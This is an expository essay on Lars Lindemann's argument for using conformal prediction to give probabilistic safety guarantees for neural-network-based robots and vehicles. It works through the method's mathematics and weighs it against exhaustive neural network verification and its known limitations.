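# Lars Lindemann's case for statistical safety guarantees in learning-enabled autonomy

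## Lindemann's subject and the statistical method he uses

Lars Lindemann is a control theorist at ETH Zurich who studies how to give safety guarantees for robots, vehicles and other machines that run partly on neural networks. He uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a record of past errors into a bound that the next error will stay within with a chosen probability. In the abstract of *Verifiable AI-Enabled Autonomous Systems with Conformal Prediction*, a talk for the Guaranteed Safe AI seminars, he writes, "I advocate for the use of conformal prediction", and contrasts it with model-based verification techniques that he calls inefficient and conservative.

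Lindemann studied engineering in Kiel, then earned a master's degree in 2016 and a doctorate in electrical engineering in 2020, both at KTH in Stockholm. Several of his early papers, listed in MaRDI's *Lars Lindemann*, concern control under signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements with deadlines, such as reaching the loading bay within ten seconds and staying out of the aisle until then. From 2020 to 2022 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania. By then his interest had moved towards learned controllers and what engineers can learn about them from data. In his Purdue seminar *Safe AI-Enabled Autonomy*, Lindemann (2022) called neural networks fragile and used risk measures from finance to compare four neural network controllers for a self-driving car. The online publication list *Lars Lindemann* includes several papers from 2023 with conformal prediction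 in the title, most about planning a path among other moving agents.

After Pennsylvania, Lindemann became an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Southern California, where he led the Safe Autonomy and Intelligent Distributed Systems lab, according to the speaker biography in Lindemann (2024), *Safe Control for Learning-Enabled Autonomy with Conformal Prediction*. He still held that post in May 2025, when he, Deshmukh and Zhao taught the method to engineers in Irvine (Lindemann, Deshmukh and Zhao, 2025, *CPS-IoT Tutorial on Practical Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems*). He is now an assistant professor at ETH Zurich's Automatic Control Laboratory, where he leads the Algorithmic Systems Theory Laboratory. The group's name comes from ScholarLink's *Dr. Lars Lindemann*, a profile page for graduate school applicants, which lists its current agenda as risk-aware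 decision-making, multi-agent systems and "formal statistical verification". *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the long survey that sets out most of his case, also gives his affiliation as ETH.

### Machines with learned parts

A learning-enabled component is a system part whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules or equations written by an engineer. A learning-enabled autonomous system is a machine that contains such components. One example is a car that predicts where pedestrians will walk. A detector finds the people in the camera image, and a trajectory predictor uses the last two seconds of each person's track to predict where that person will be three seconds later. A planner then picks a path that avoids those positions. The detector and the predictor are neural networks, and in some designs the planner and the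 steering controller are too.

The predictor comes from data because there are no good equations for how pedestrians behave. M. Prashar writes in a 2024 master's thesis, listed on a repository page that also names Lindemann (TU Delft's *Lars Lindemann*), that the decision-making of agents outside the planner's control can be difficult to model analytically.

Lindemann and colleagues give three reasons why learned components are fragile. The first is how they are trained. A training algorithm adjusts millions of weights to reduce an error that is a "highly nonconvex" function of those weights, meaning that it has many valleys. The algorithm settles in one of them, with no assurance that it is the deepest or that the network behaves sensibly on inputs outside the training set. The second reason is a lack of robustness. A few centimetres of jitter in a pedestrian's tracked position may be enough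 to move the predicted position from the pavement into the road. The third is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions that produced the data and those the system meets in use. For example, a predictor trained on dry afternoons may have to cope with people hurrying through rain. Errors compound as they pass from one component to the next. If the detector misplaces a pedestrian by half a metre, the predictor extrapolates from the wrong place, and the planner steers by the result.

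The traditional approach in computer science is worst-case verification, which means proving that a property holds for every allowed input or behaviour. For a single network μ, the statement to prove has the form "for every input u that meets condition A, the output μ(u) meets condition B". For the pedestrian predictor, condition A might be that the person has moved no faster than 2 metres per second, and condition B that the predicted position lies within 8 metres of the last observed one. A verification method is sound if it certifies a network only when the property holds. A sound method may still fail to certify a safe network, unless it is also complete, meaning that it certifies every network for which the property holds.

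That example property concerns only the network. The planner must account for how far the real pedestrian will be from the predicted position, which no analysis of the network's weights can determine because it depends on the pedestrian. One could bound this distance using the physical limits of human movement. But someone who might start running at 3 metres per second could be anywhere within 9 metres of their starting point after three seconds, and a car that avoided every such area would hardly move in a city. Lindemann and colleagues therefore give up strict soundness and look for a smaller bound that holds with a stated probability.

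### Conformal prediction, step by step

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed conformal prediction well before roboticists took an interest in it. Lindemann's papers use a version called split conformal prediction.

1. Collect recorded crossings and divide them. Train the predictor on one part and set aside K crossings, the calibration data, which the training never touches.
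2. Choose a nonconformity score, the number to be bounded. Here it is the distance in metres between the predicted spot and the spot where the pedestrian really was three seconds later. A large score means a poor prediction.
3. Compute the score on each of the K calibration crossings, which gives R₁, …, R_K.
4. Choose a failure probability δ, the largest acceptable chance that the bound will fail. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest and take the p-th smallest, where p = ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call that score C.

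Write R₀ for the score on a new crossing, which nobody can compute in advance because the pedestrian has not walked yet. The guarantee is

Prob(R₀ ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose there are 99 calibration crossings and δ is 0.05. Then (K+1)(1−δ) is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest of the 99 recorded errors. If C is 1.2 metres, the car draws a circle of that radius around each predicted position. With probability at least 95%, the circle contains the new pedestrian's actual position. This probability is taken over the draw of both the 99 calibration crossings and the new one.

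The proof is a counting argument. Sorting the new score with the 99 old ones from smallest to largest gives it a rank from 1 to 100, assuming for now that no two scores are equal. If the new crossing comes from the same source as the others, nothing distinguishes its score from theirs, so each rank has probability 1/100. The chance of a rank of 95 or lower is therefore 95/100.

C is the 95th smallest of the old scores, so the new score R₀ is at most C exactly when no more than 94 old scores lie below it, which means its rank is 95 or lower. The probability of this is 0.95. For general K and δ, the same count gives a probability of p/(K+1), which is at least 1−δ because p is (K+1)(1−δ) rounded up. Ties can only raise the probability. Without ties, the rounding adds less than 1/(K+1), so the bound is also tight. With 99 crossings, the true coverage (the probability that the bound holds) then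 cannot exceed 96%.

With 20 calibration crossings and a 95% target, the formula gives p = ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = 20, which selects the largest score. By the rank argument, a new score falls at or below it with probability 20/21, or just over 95%. It is easy to use K instead of K+1 by mistake, which would select the 19th score. That score covers 95% of the calibration crossings, but a new score falls at or below it with probability only 19/21, or about 90%. In the survey, Lindemann and colleagues build in the correction by adding an artificial score of infinity to the calibration list to stand in for the case that has not happened yet.

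When there is too little data, p is larger than K and, because of that stand-in, the method returns C = ∞, a circle that covers the whole city, so the guarantee is true but useless. A finite bound requires K ≥ (1−δ)/δ, which means 19 calibration cases for a failure probability of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. Computing the bound means sorting a list of numbers, which takes little computation even for large K, and the amount does not grow with the size of the network.

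Lindemann and colleagues also test the theorem on a simulated robot that must reach two places whose positions it learns from noisy sensors. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors, and δ is 0.05. They repeat the procedure 500 times, each time with fresh calibration data and one fresh test case. The bound holds in 96.3% of the runs with K = 100, in 94.7% with K = 500 and in 95.7% with K = 1,000. Over 500 runs, such a figure varies by chance by about one percentage point in either direction, so the 94.7% result, though just under 95%, is not evidence against the theorem.

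The guarantee holds for any score that the engineer fixes without looking at the calibration data, but the choice of score affects how useful the bound is. If the score is plain distance, every pedestrian gets a circle of the same size, whether an adult walking steadily along a pavement or a child chasing a ball. The engineer can instead train a second network to estimate the size of the error for each input, and divide the distance by that estimate. The radius then becomes C times the estimate, small for the adult and large for the child, and the rank argument still holds. A score can also measure the margin by which a whole manoeuvre misses a safety requirement, so that the bound applies directly to safety. Lindemann and colleagues admit that there is no general rule for picking the best score.

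### What "distribution-free" means

Lindemann and Deshmukh describe the method as "distribution-free" in the slides for their 2025 survey, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, and add that it needs no assumptions on the predictor. Both claims follow from the proof. The count of ranks is the same whether the errors follow a bell curve, have two peaks, or have a long tail of rare large misses. The proof also doesn't depend on the network's size or on whether the engineer can inspect its weights. A badly trained predictor still gets a valid bound, but a wide one.

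The proof depends on each rank being equally likely, which is an assumption about how the data arise. This assumption is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the K+1 scores does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. The talk abstract *Uncertainty Quantification through Conformal Regressors and Predictive Systems* therefore calls exchangeability weaker than the standard assumption of independent, identically distributed data. For example, if someone draws 100 crossings at random without replacement from an archive of 5,000, the draws are not independent, because each one changes what is left. The proof still works because every order of the draws is equally likely.

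The method does not work if the calibration data are 99 consecutive video frames of one pedestrian and the new example is a frame of somebody else, because the 99 errors resemble one another and the new error may well be larger than all of them. It also does not work if the engineers trained the predictor on the calibration crossings. A network tends to do better on examples from its own training set, so the calibration errors would be too small and the new error would rank too high. Step 1 splits the data to prevent this. A variant called full conformal prediction avoids the split by treating all the data alike, but the survey leaves it aside because it has to train a new predictor for every candidate position of the pedestrian.

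Conditions can also change between calibration and use. If a manufacturer records its crossings in July and the car drives in January, the ranks may no longer be equally likely, and the 95% guarantee is no longer proven. Lindemann and colleagues count this among the major challenges for the method. They note that in robotics and driving, the calibration data sometimes exist only in simulation, and even a photorealistic simulator differs from real streets.

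## Lindemann's argument and how the guarantees are built

Lindemann's case starts from the difficulty of worst-case verification, which is NP-hard for neural networks. In the worst case, the running time of every known algorithm grows extremely fast with the size of the network. For example, a common type of neuron passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. For any one pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But 50 neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, about a million billion. Complete verifiers search these patterns with general-purpose solvers, which can rule out many at once. In their survey with Zhao, Yu and Pappas, Lindemann and Deshmukh report that such methods are still hard to scale in practice.

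Faster methods stay sound but give up completeness. Instead of searching, they compute a region that contains every possible output and usually many impossible ones. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each carry a copy of x, and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only each neuron's range can establish only that it lies between −1 and 1. If the output has to stay below 0.5, the verifier cannot certify the network, even though it is safe. Better tools track some of the links between neurons, but they still over-approximate.

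Both problems get worse when a network controls a machine, because its output at one step changes its input at the next. The verifier has to pass its oversized region through this loop at every step, and the region tends to grow. Lindemann and colleagues credit model-based tools with successes on autonomous race cars, emergency braking and aircraft collision avoidance, but they regard these as smaller problems and consider the tools' use on real-world learning-enabled systems still limited.

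### Giving up soundness

Lindemann's answer is to prove a weaker statement. It keeps conditions A and B but replaces "every input u" with an input u drawn at random from a distribution D over the inputs that meet A:

Prob(μ(u) meets B) ≥ 1 − δ.

Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that they "give up on soundness", and they call the new kind of method "probabilistically sound". With δ = 0.05, a certified network may still break the requirement on one input in twenty.

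The new statement also depends on a distribution D, which the old one did not mention. Sometimes D comes with the problem, as when the inputs are pedestrians at real crossings. In other cases the original question involves no probabilities, and the engineer has to invent D, for instance by sampling evenly from all allowed inputs. Sampling walking speeds evenly between 0 and 2 metres per second would give a shuffle of 0.1 metres per second the same weight as an ordinary walk, so a 95% guarantee over those samples would not establish the same guarantee on the street. The survey's advice is to work out carefully which case applies.

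In return, Lindemann claims, the method is simple, general and efficient. Many verification tools work only on certain types of network, whereas the quantile procedure still works when researchers adopt a new design. Noise is also easier to handle. A worst-case verifier has to cover every possible disturbance, which takes more computation or makes the result more conservative, while calibration data recorded with a noisy sensor already reflect how often different amounts of noise occur.

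Besides slow or cautious verifiers, Lindemann also criticizes data-driven approaches that estimate uncertainty only heuristically. In his Oxford talk, *Verifiable Learning-Enabled Systems using Conformal Prediction*, he contrasts them with his planning method, which he wants to keep a formal guarantee as well as scale. The *CPS-IoT Tutorial on Practical Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems* includes a third condition in its definition of "practical", that even a novice should find the algorithms easy to understand and extend.

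### Replacing or complementing formal methods

Lindemann's wording on older methods varies. The survey recommends conformal prediction as a "lightweight alternative" where learned components are too complex for traditional verification and control. At Oxford, Lindemann said existing model-based techniques are "either conservative or have scalability issues", and said much the same of optimization techniques in San Diego in 2024. In the abstract for the Guaranteed Safe AI seminars, Lindemann says older methods have both problems. The survey does not support this as a general claim, because it attributes scalability problems to complete methods and conservatism to incomplete ones.

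His own designs still use many older methods. His planners use model predictive control, a standard technique in which a computer plans the best sequence of actions over the next few seconds, carries out the first action and then plans again. This requires an equation for how the robot itself moves. He writes complex requirements in signal temporal logic and translates them into mixed integer programs, a type of optimization problem that some complete verifiers also use. His programs encode the robot's plan rather than a network's weights, so the size of the network does not slow the solver.

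Lindemann and colleagues call this control work a "hybrid" of model-based and statistical techniques. They also say that conformal prediction can complement the Kalman filter, a classic method for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements. The filter is optimal for linear systems with bell-curve noise. These conditions rarely hold in practice, and a conformal bound on the filter's errors does not require them. Lindemann therefore wants to replace the exhaustive analysis of learned components but keep the formal languages and control theory around them. A group at the University of Florida, with collaborators at RPI, combines the two approaches even more closely, using conformal prediction for a vision network and exhaustive reachability analysis for the rest of the system.

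### Checking a component

The simplest use is to check a single network. In one of the survey's examples, a simulated robot drives at constant forward and turning speeds, with a little noise in its position. A small network predicts the robot's position ten time steps ahead from its starting position, heading and speed. The prediction must fall inside a circle of radius 3, which Lindemann and colleagues chose from prior knowledge of the robot's physics. The nonconformity score is the squared distance from the predicted position to the centre of the circle, minus 9, so it is negative inside the circle and positive outside.

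They draw K starting states at random, run the network on each and compute the bound C for δ = 0.05. A new score will be at most C with probability at least 95%. If C is negative, the prediction will therefore be inside the circle with at least that probability, and the check succeeds. Over 500 repetitions with fresh data, the average bound was −0.51 for K = 100, −0.75 for K = 500 and −0.81 for K = 1,000. A bound of −0.81 means the prediction lies within about 2.86 of the centre, which leaves 0.14 to spare. More data helps partly because the correction for small samples shrinks. C is the 96th smallest score out of 100, but the 951st smallest out of 1,000.

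A bound of zero or more is inconclusive. The engineer can then reverse the sign of the score and test whether predictions fall outside the circle with probability at least 95%. A network whose predictions land inside the circle 80% of the time should normally pass neither test. As with the pedestrian predictor, a successful check covers only the network's output, not where the robot actually ends up.

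Other requirements work the same way once the engineer has turned them into a number that is positive when the requirement holds. Suppose a network has one output for the accelerator and one for the brake, and at least one of them must be negative at any time. The margin is the larger of the two outputs after their signs are reversed. Outputs of 3 and −2 give a margin of 2, so the requirement holds, while outputs of 3 and 1 give a margin of −1, which is a violation. The score C is the margin with its sign reversed, so a negative C again means success.

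The same method applies to a whole system, using complete runs instead of single inputs. Lindemann and colleagues test a neural network that balances a pole on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right. For 228 time steps, the pole's angle must stay within 0.2 of upright and the cart within 4.5 of its starting area's centre. The margin of a run is the smallest amount of room left on either limit at any step. For K = 100, 300 and 500, the average bound on the score was about −0.113, so in a new run the controller keeps at least about 0.113 of room on both limits with probability 95%. Getting this result required hundreds of runs of the system, but no equations for the network or the cart.

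### Planning with an error bound

A planner can use the bound to decide how much room to leave. The simulated robot that has to reach two places known only from noisy sensors must come within 0.6 of one at time step 5 and within 0.6 of the other at step 15. Write p for the robot's position at the relevant step, r for the true target and s for the sensor's reading of the target. The planner knows s but not r. It therefore aims for a tighter tolerance around the reading:

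‖p − s‖ ≤ 0.6 − C.

The direct distance from p to r cannot exceed the length of a detour through s. This is the triangle inequality, and it gives

‖p − r‖ ≤ ‖p − s‖ + ‖s − r‖ ≤ (0.6 − C) + C = 0.6

whenever the sensor error ‖s − r‖ is at most C. Because the score is the larger of the two sensor errors, both errors stay within C together with probability at least 95%, and so the robot reaches both targets with at least that probability. If C were 0.1, the robot would have to come within 0.5 of each reading. If C were above 0.6, no plan could satisfy the constraint, and the planner would need a better sensor or a higher δ.

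The same subtraction works for moving obstacles. If a car has to stay 2 metres from a pedestrian and C is 1.2 metres, it stays 3.2 metres from the predicted position. But the car needs a bound that holds for every future step at once. One way to get this is to split the failure probability evenly among the steps, so that with 20 steps and δ = 0.05 each step gets 0.0025. A finite bound then takes at least 399 calibration trajectories instead of 19, and the regions become too large, because the calculation covers the worst case, in which failures at different steps never coincide.

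Lindemann and colleagues prefer to give each trajectory a single score, the largest of its 20 prediction errors. Errors several steps ahead are usually larger and would dominate this maximum, so they first divide each error by the largest error seen at that step in 50 extra trajectories. They compared this method with splitting δ on simulated pedestrians, predicting 2.5 seconds ahead with 596 calibration trajectories. Splitting δ gave an average coverage of 99.4%, which was far more cautious than the 95% target required. The single score gave 94.6%, with smaller regions. Computing the 20 divisors took 0.00016 seconds. A slower method that optimizes them took 0.083 seconds and gave somewhat smaller regions.

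Replanning reduces the caution further. A robot that plans once needs a bound on where each pedestrian will be many steps later. If it instead replans at every step, it carries out only its next action before observing the pedestrians again, so its safety guarantee needs only bounds on one-step predictions. In a simulation with three pedestrians, the replanning robot took a less cautious path than one that followed its first plan throughout. But the proof assumes that the planner finds a permissible plan at every step, and Lindemann and colleagues say that guaranteeing this in general is an open problem. The basic method also assumes that the pedestrians do not react to the robot, an assumption that *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) sets out to relax.

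The robot may also be unsure of its own position. In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (2023), Yang, Pappas and colleagues, including Lindemann, consider a one-tenth-scale race car that uses a neural network to estimate its state from laser scans. The problem is circular because the estimation error depends on where the car is, the car's position depends on its controller, and the controller depends on the error bound. They break the circle by laying a grid over the states the car might visit and calibrating an error bound at every grid point. The controller uses the largest of these bounds, plus an allowance for states between the points.

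The guarantee covers the time between two updates of the controls. Over m updates it falls to (1 − δ)ᵐ, so a 99% guarantee per interval becomes about 60% after 50 updates. To keep 95% over those 50 intervals, δ must be about 0.001, and the minimum-data formula then requires about 975 calibration readings at every grid point. The method needs no model of the noise, but the engineer must know how sharply the sensor reading and the network's estimate can change from one state to the next.

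### Watching a system while it runs

A system that passed its checks before use can still fail on the one run in a thousand that a 99.9% guarantee leaves out. Lindemann and colleagues therefore recommend adding runtime verification, checking the system against its requirements while it operates. A simple monitor looks only at what has happened so far and often has to return "inconclusive". Their monitors use a neural network to predict the rest of the run.

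Their test case is a simulated F-16 fighter. Over 150 time steps, the aircraft must never drop below 100 feet, and whenever it is below 300 feet its speed must not exceed 650 feet per second. The monitor makes its judgement at step 80. For altitude h and speed s, the margin at one step is

min(h − 100, max(h − 300, 650 − s)),

and the margin of the flight is the smallest of these values over all steps. At 250 feet and 630 feet per second, for example, the margin is 20: the aircraft is low enough for the speed limit to apply, and it is 20 feet per second under that limit.

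The version they call accurate works directly on this number. For each of 700 calibration flights, they subtract the real flight's margin from the predicted flight's margin to get a score. A positive score means the prediction was too optimistic. With δ = 0.05, C is the 666th smallest score. On a new flight, the monitor subtracts C from the predicted margin, and if the result is positive, the flight will meet the requirement with probability at least 95%. The bound held in 93.4% of 500 repetitions, slightly under the target, but chance alone would produce a shortfall this large in roughly one such experiment out of fifteen.

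The accurate monitor returns only a single number, so a pilot who gets a warning cannot tell whether the problem is altitude or speed, or when it will occur. The interpretable monitor first draws a region around every predicted future state, as the planner does, and then finds the worst margin within each region. If the predicted altitude at step 120 is 180 feet and the region extends 100 feet in each direction, the pilot can see that the aircraft might fall below the 100-foot limit at that step.

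This detail makes the monitor more cautious. It assumes the worst altitude and the worst speed at every remaining step, although no single flight is likely to combine them all. In the F-16 test, its coverage was well above 95%, and its bounds were looser than the accurate monitor's. A more cautious monitor raises more false alarms, so Lindemann's complaint about conservative verification partly applies to this design too.

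The abstracts for Lindemann's talks at Oxford and the Guaranteed Safe AI seminars describe the monitors as computing the probability that the system will violate its specification. The survey's monitors work slightly differently, because the engineer fixes δ beforehand and the monitor returns a lower bound on the margin. If δ is 0.05, a positive bound supports the claim that the system will satisfy its specification with probability at least 95%, but it does not put the risk of this particular flight at, say, 2%.

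A monitor that predicts whole trajectories can switch to a new requirement without retraining. An alternative is to train a network to predict the margin directly. Lindemann and colleagues consider that network easier to train, but each requirement needs a new one. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) addresses changing requirements for camera-based systems and cites Lindemann's work on these monitors.

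### Tighter regions and the lack of hardware tests

Much of the newer work tries to make the regions smaller. A car approaching a junction may turn left or right, and a single circle covering both paths also blocks the empty space between them. In a 2024 paper, whose abstract is on the site of the University of Pennsylvania research group xLab, Tumu, Lindemann and colleagues instead fit several simple shapes to the prediction errors. This cut the area of the regions by up to 68% in case studies of F-16s and autonomous vehicles. The method must reserve some data to choose the shapes, just as the planner above needed 50 extra trajectories for its divisors. In a May 2026 preprint listed in MCML's *Research Group Matthias Althoff*, Lützow, Lindemann and colleagues aim to optimize the regions without splitting the data.

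The robot, cart, pedestrian, F-16 and race car experiments all took place in simulation. Lindemann and colleagues list "impressive real-world demonstrations" among the things their field still has to achieve. Simulation is a reasonable way to check the mathematics because it allows 500 repetitions with fresh data each time. But when the same simulator produces the calibration and test runs, the data are exchangeable by construction, as the theorem requires. Coverage close to 95% then confirms that the theorem and the code are right, but it doesn't show whether data from a real machine would be exchangeable.

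## What a probability gives up compared with a proof

A worst-case proof also covers inputs that nobody thought to test. This matters most when someone is deliberately searching for a failure, or failures are so rare that no realistic sample would contain one. A conformal bound covers only what the distribution D makes likely, and one bad input among a billion good ones hardly changes the probability it bounds.

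An artificial test set from the annual competition for neural network verifiers shows how wide the gap between a probability and a proof can be. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 logic puzzles, each with up to 100 yes-or-no variables, into small networks. Each variable became an input between 0 and 1. A network violates its requirement only when every input is exactly 0 or 1 and the inputs solve the puzzle. Half the puzzles have a solution, so half the networks are unsafe.

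Suppose an engineer checks these networks with conformal prediction and samples the inputs evenly between 0 and 1. The probability of drawing an input made up only of exact zeros and ones is zero, so every score is safe and all 100 networks pass. Each network does meet the requirement on a random input with probability at least 95%, but 50 of the networks are unsafe. Sampling only zeros and ones would be a better choice of D, but if a puzzle with 100 variables has a single solution, each draw would still have only one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of finding it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four verifiers classified all 100 networks correctly.

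High accuracy on typical images gives little protection against someone who chooses the image. Another test set uses three networks that recognise traffic signs and are right 96%, 95% and 82% of the time on ordinary German test images. The verifier checks whether changing each pixel value by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 can make a network misread a given image. The best tool found such a change in 36 of 45 cases and could not prove safety in any of the other nine.

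The survey's check of a robot's position predictor also relies on an invented distribution D. Lindemann and Deshmukh drew the robot's starting heading from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a heading of 0.5 or more in either direction comes up less than once in a million draws. The resulting 95% guarantee applies to robots whose starting conditions are drawn from D.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

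Much of Lindemann's case rests on the claim that exhaustive verification does not scale, and the competition gives a current measure of how well it does. In each instance, a verifier has a limited time to prove that a network meets a requirement or find an input that breaks it. In the main track in 2026, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. It ran on a machine with one graphics card, and the time limits averaged less than two and a half minutes. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

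The winner's results varied widely between test sets:

| Test set | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Camera-based steering of a taxiing aircraft | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Stability of a simplified quadrotor | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
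| Small object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers trained for provable robustness | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Many questions about a single network and a limited range of inputs should therefore not be called "intractable." A network's size alone is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the questions about them unresolved. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions. But the test set's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal when a verifier wrongly certifies an unsafe network.

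The classifiers trained for provable robustness come from Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University. In a larger trial, he ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the queries about one of the six networks.

The competition's success rate can't be used as an estimate for real machines, because designers simplified several networks so that verifiers could handle them. The object detector, for example, takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and has a much smaller core than the YOLOv2 model it is based on. The control problems are also small, with up to six input variables. Lindemann's complaint about scale still applies to whole vehicles with cameras, but his survey's general description of verifiers as struggling in practice now understates what they can do.

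A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Of these answers, 955 came from Agate, an early prototype with a late bug, and one came from α,β-CROWN. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers analyse the network using exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs it rounds. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually output proofs that can be checked separately.

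Some verifiers now offer conformal prediction as an option. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, has a conformal mode that scales better to larger networks and inputs, "although only probabilistic guarantees can be provided", according to the tool's description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. NNV's successor, n2v, entered the 2026 competition with a similar mode.

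### Failures too rare to sample

Aviation engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. For δ = 10⁻⁹, the condition K ≥ (1−δ)/δ requires 999,999,999 calibration cases, compared with 19 for δ = 0.05. With this minimum number, C is the largest score, so the check succeeds only if every case was safe. If one case failed, C must be the second-largest score, which requires K + 1 ≥ 2/δ, or 1,999,999,999 cases, and each further failure adds another billion.

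If one case is an hour of operation, a billion cases take about 114,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 machines running day and night would need more than 11 years, and a new version of the network would generally require fresh data. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the classic form of this argument in 1993 and concluded that testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. They also rejected the popular workaround of running several separately written programs and multiplying their small failure probabilities. This works only if the programs fail independently, which no feasible experiment can show at such low failure rates. Butler and Finelli were writing about software in general, but their arithmetic also applies to conformal prediction.

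A proof needs no samples. The aircraft collision-avoidance test set contains 45 networks that tell a pilot which way to turn. In the published timings, the verifier α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds to prove a requirement for every input in a continuous range. Such a proof covers the network's advice, but not the sensors that supply its inputs or the pilot who receives the advice.

Lindemann's side has two replies. First, a simulator can easily produce a billion cases, although the guarantee then covers the simulator's conditions. Second, the bound can fail without an accident. A pedestrian who steps outside the 1.2-metre circle may still be far from the car, and emergency braking may prevent a collision. An engineer may therefore accept a δ of 5% for the bound while requiring a much lower accident rate, but the conformal guarantee does not establish that lower rate.

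A probability also doesn't limit how badly a bound can fail. Lindemann and Deshmukh discuss this when estimating the largest output a network can produce. They choose the smallest δ that gives a finite bound, which makes C the largest value in the sample. With 999 samples, a new value exceeds C with probability at most 0.1%, but the excess could be a centimetre or ten metres. For such questions they point to extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that models the far end, or tail, of a distribution. Its estimates need assumptions about how the tail behaves, which conformal prediction was meant to avoid.

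### An average over easy and hard cases

A guarantee of 95% is also an average over the situations in D. Suppose a tenth of crossings happen in fog. If the circle contains the pedestrian every time in clear weather but only half the time in fog, the overall rate is

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%.

The guarantee holds, and the car is unreliable whenever it is foggy.

Ideally, the bound would hold with 95% probability for each particular input. Lindemann and Deshmukh acknowledge that this is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. Inputs like positions and speeds almost never repeat exactly, so the calibration data contain no other example of a particular crossing. Without assuming that similar crossings have similar errors, we cannot rule out that this one is exceptional.

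Engineers can still make the region depend on the input. Besides the scaled errors described earlier, the survey covers conformalized quantile regression, in which a model predicts a lower and an upper limit for each case. Suppose it predicts that a pedestrian will be between 1 metre to the left of a line and 2 metres to the right. The score is how far the real position falls outside these limits, and it is negative if the position is inside. If C is 0.2 metres, the method extends the range by 0.2 metres on each side. A good model will already predict a wider range in fog. But the guarantee is still an average, so a model that underestimates the effect of fog can leave foggy crossings poorly covered.

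Calibrating separately on foggy crossings gives a guarantee for fog. At the 95% level, this takes at least 19 foggy crossings, or about 190 crossings in total if a tenth are foggy. The number of crossings required grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as fog, darkness or a child in the group, produce 1,024 combinations, which require at least 19,456 crossings even if the data are spread evenly across them.

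The engineer may not know in advance which group will have a high failure rate. One blunt solution is to lower the overall failure probability to 0.5%. Even if all the failures fall within one group containing a tenth of cases, that group's failure rate is at most 0.005/0.1, or 5%. The lower probability requires at least 199 calibration cases and makes the regions larger everywhere. In 2021, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed that a method that has to work for every distribution and every such group cannot do much better. Like Butler and Finelli, they were addressing a general statistical problem, not Lindemann's work.

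### An unlucky calibration set

The marginal guarantee also averages over the draw of the calibration data. A manufacturer would normally calibrate once and install the same C in every car. If the recorded crossings happen to be unusually easy, every car gets a circle that is too small, and the error does not average out across cars.

With 19 crossings and δ = 0.05, C is the largest of the 19 scores. Its true coverage is below 90% if all 19 scores fall within the lowest 90% of the error distribution, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. With 99 crossings, the chance of coverage below 90% drops to about 2.5%. Lindemann and Deshmukh give a formula for how coverage varies from one calibration set to another. For a 95% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 2.2 percentage points with 99 cases and 0.7 with 999.

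In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues argue that this spread makes the standard guarantee much less useful when data are scarce. Their criticism concerns conformal prediction in general. Their example is aircraft design, where engineers want an error bound for each region of the airframe but have few expensive measurements in each. They propose a guarantee about the coverage of a single calibrated predictor. This guarantee approaches the standard one as the data set grows.

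Lindemann's survey already contains a repair of this kind, the calibration-conditional guarantee. The engineer chooses a second number, β, as the allowed chance of an unlucky calibration set. With probability at least 1 − β over the calibration data, the bound then covers new cases at a rate of at least 1 − δ. The simplest version raises the quantile level from 1 − δ to

1 − δ + √(ln(1/β) / (2K)).

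For δ = 0.05, β = 0.01 and K = 1,000, the added term is 0.048. This raises the level to 0.998, so C becomes the 999th smallest score instead of the 951st, which can be far larger if the errors have a long tail. For K = 100, the added term is 0.152, which raises the level above 1, so there is no finite bound. With these values of δ and β, the formula needs at least 961 calibration cases to give a finite bound.

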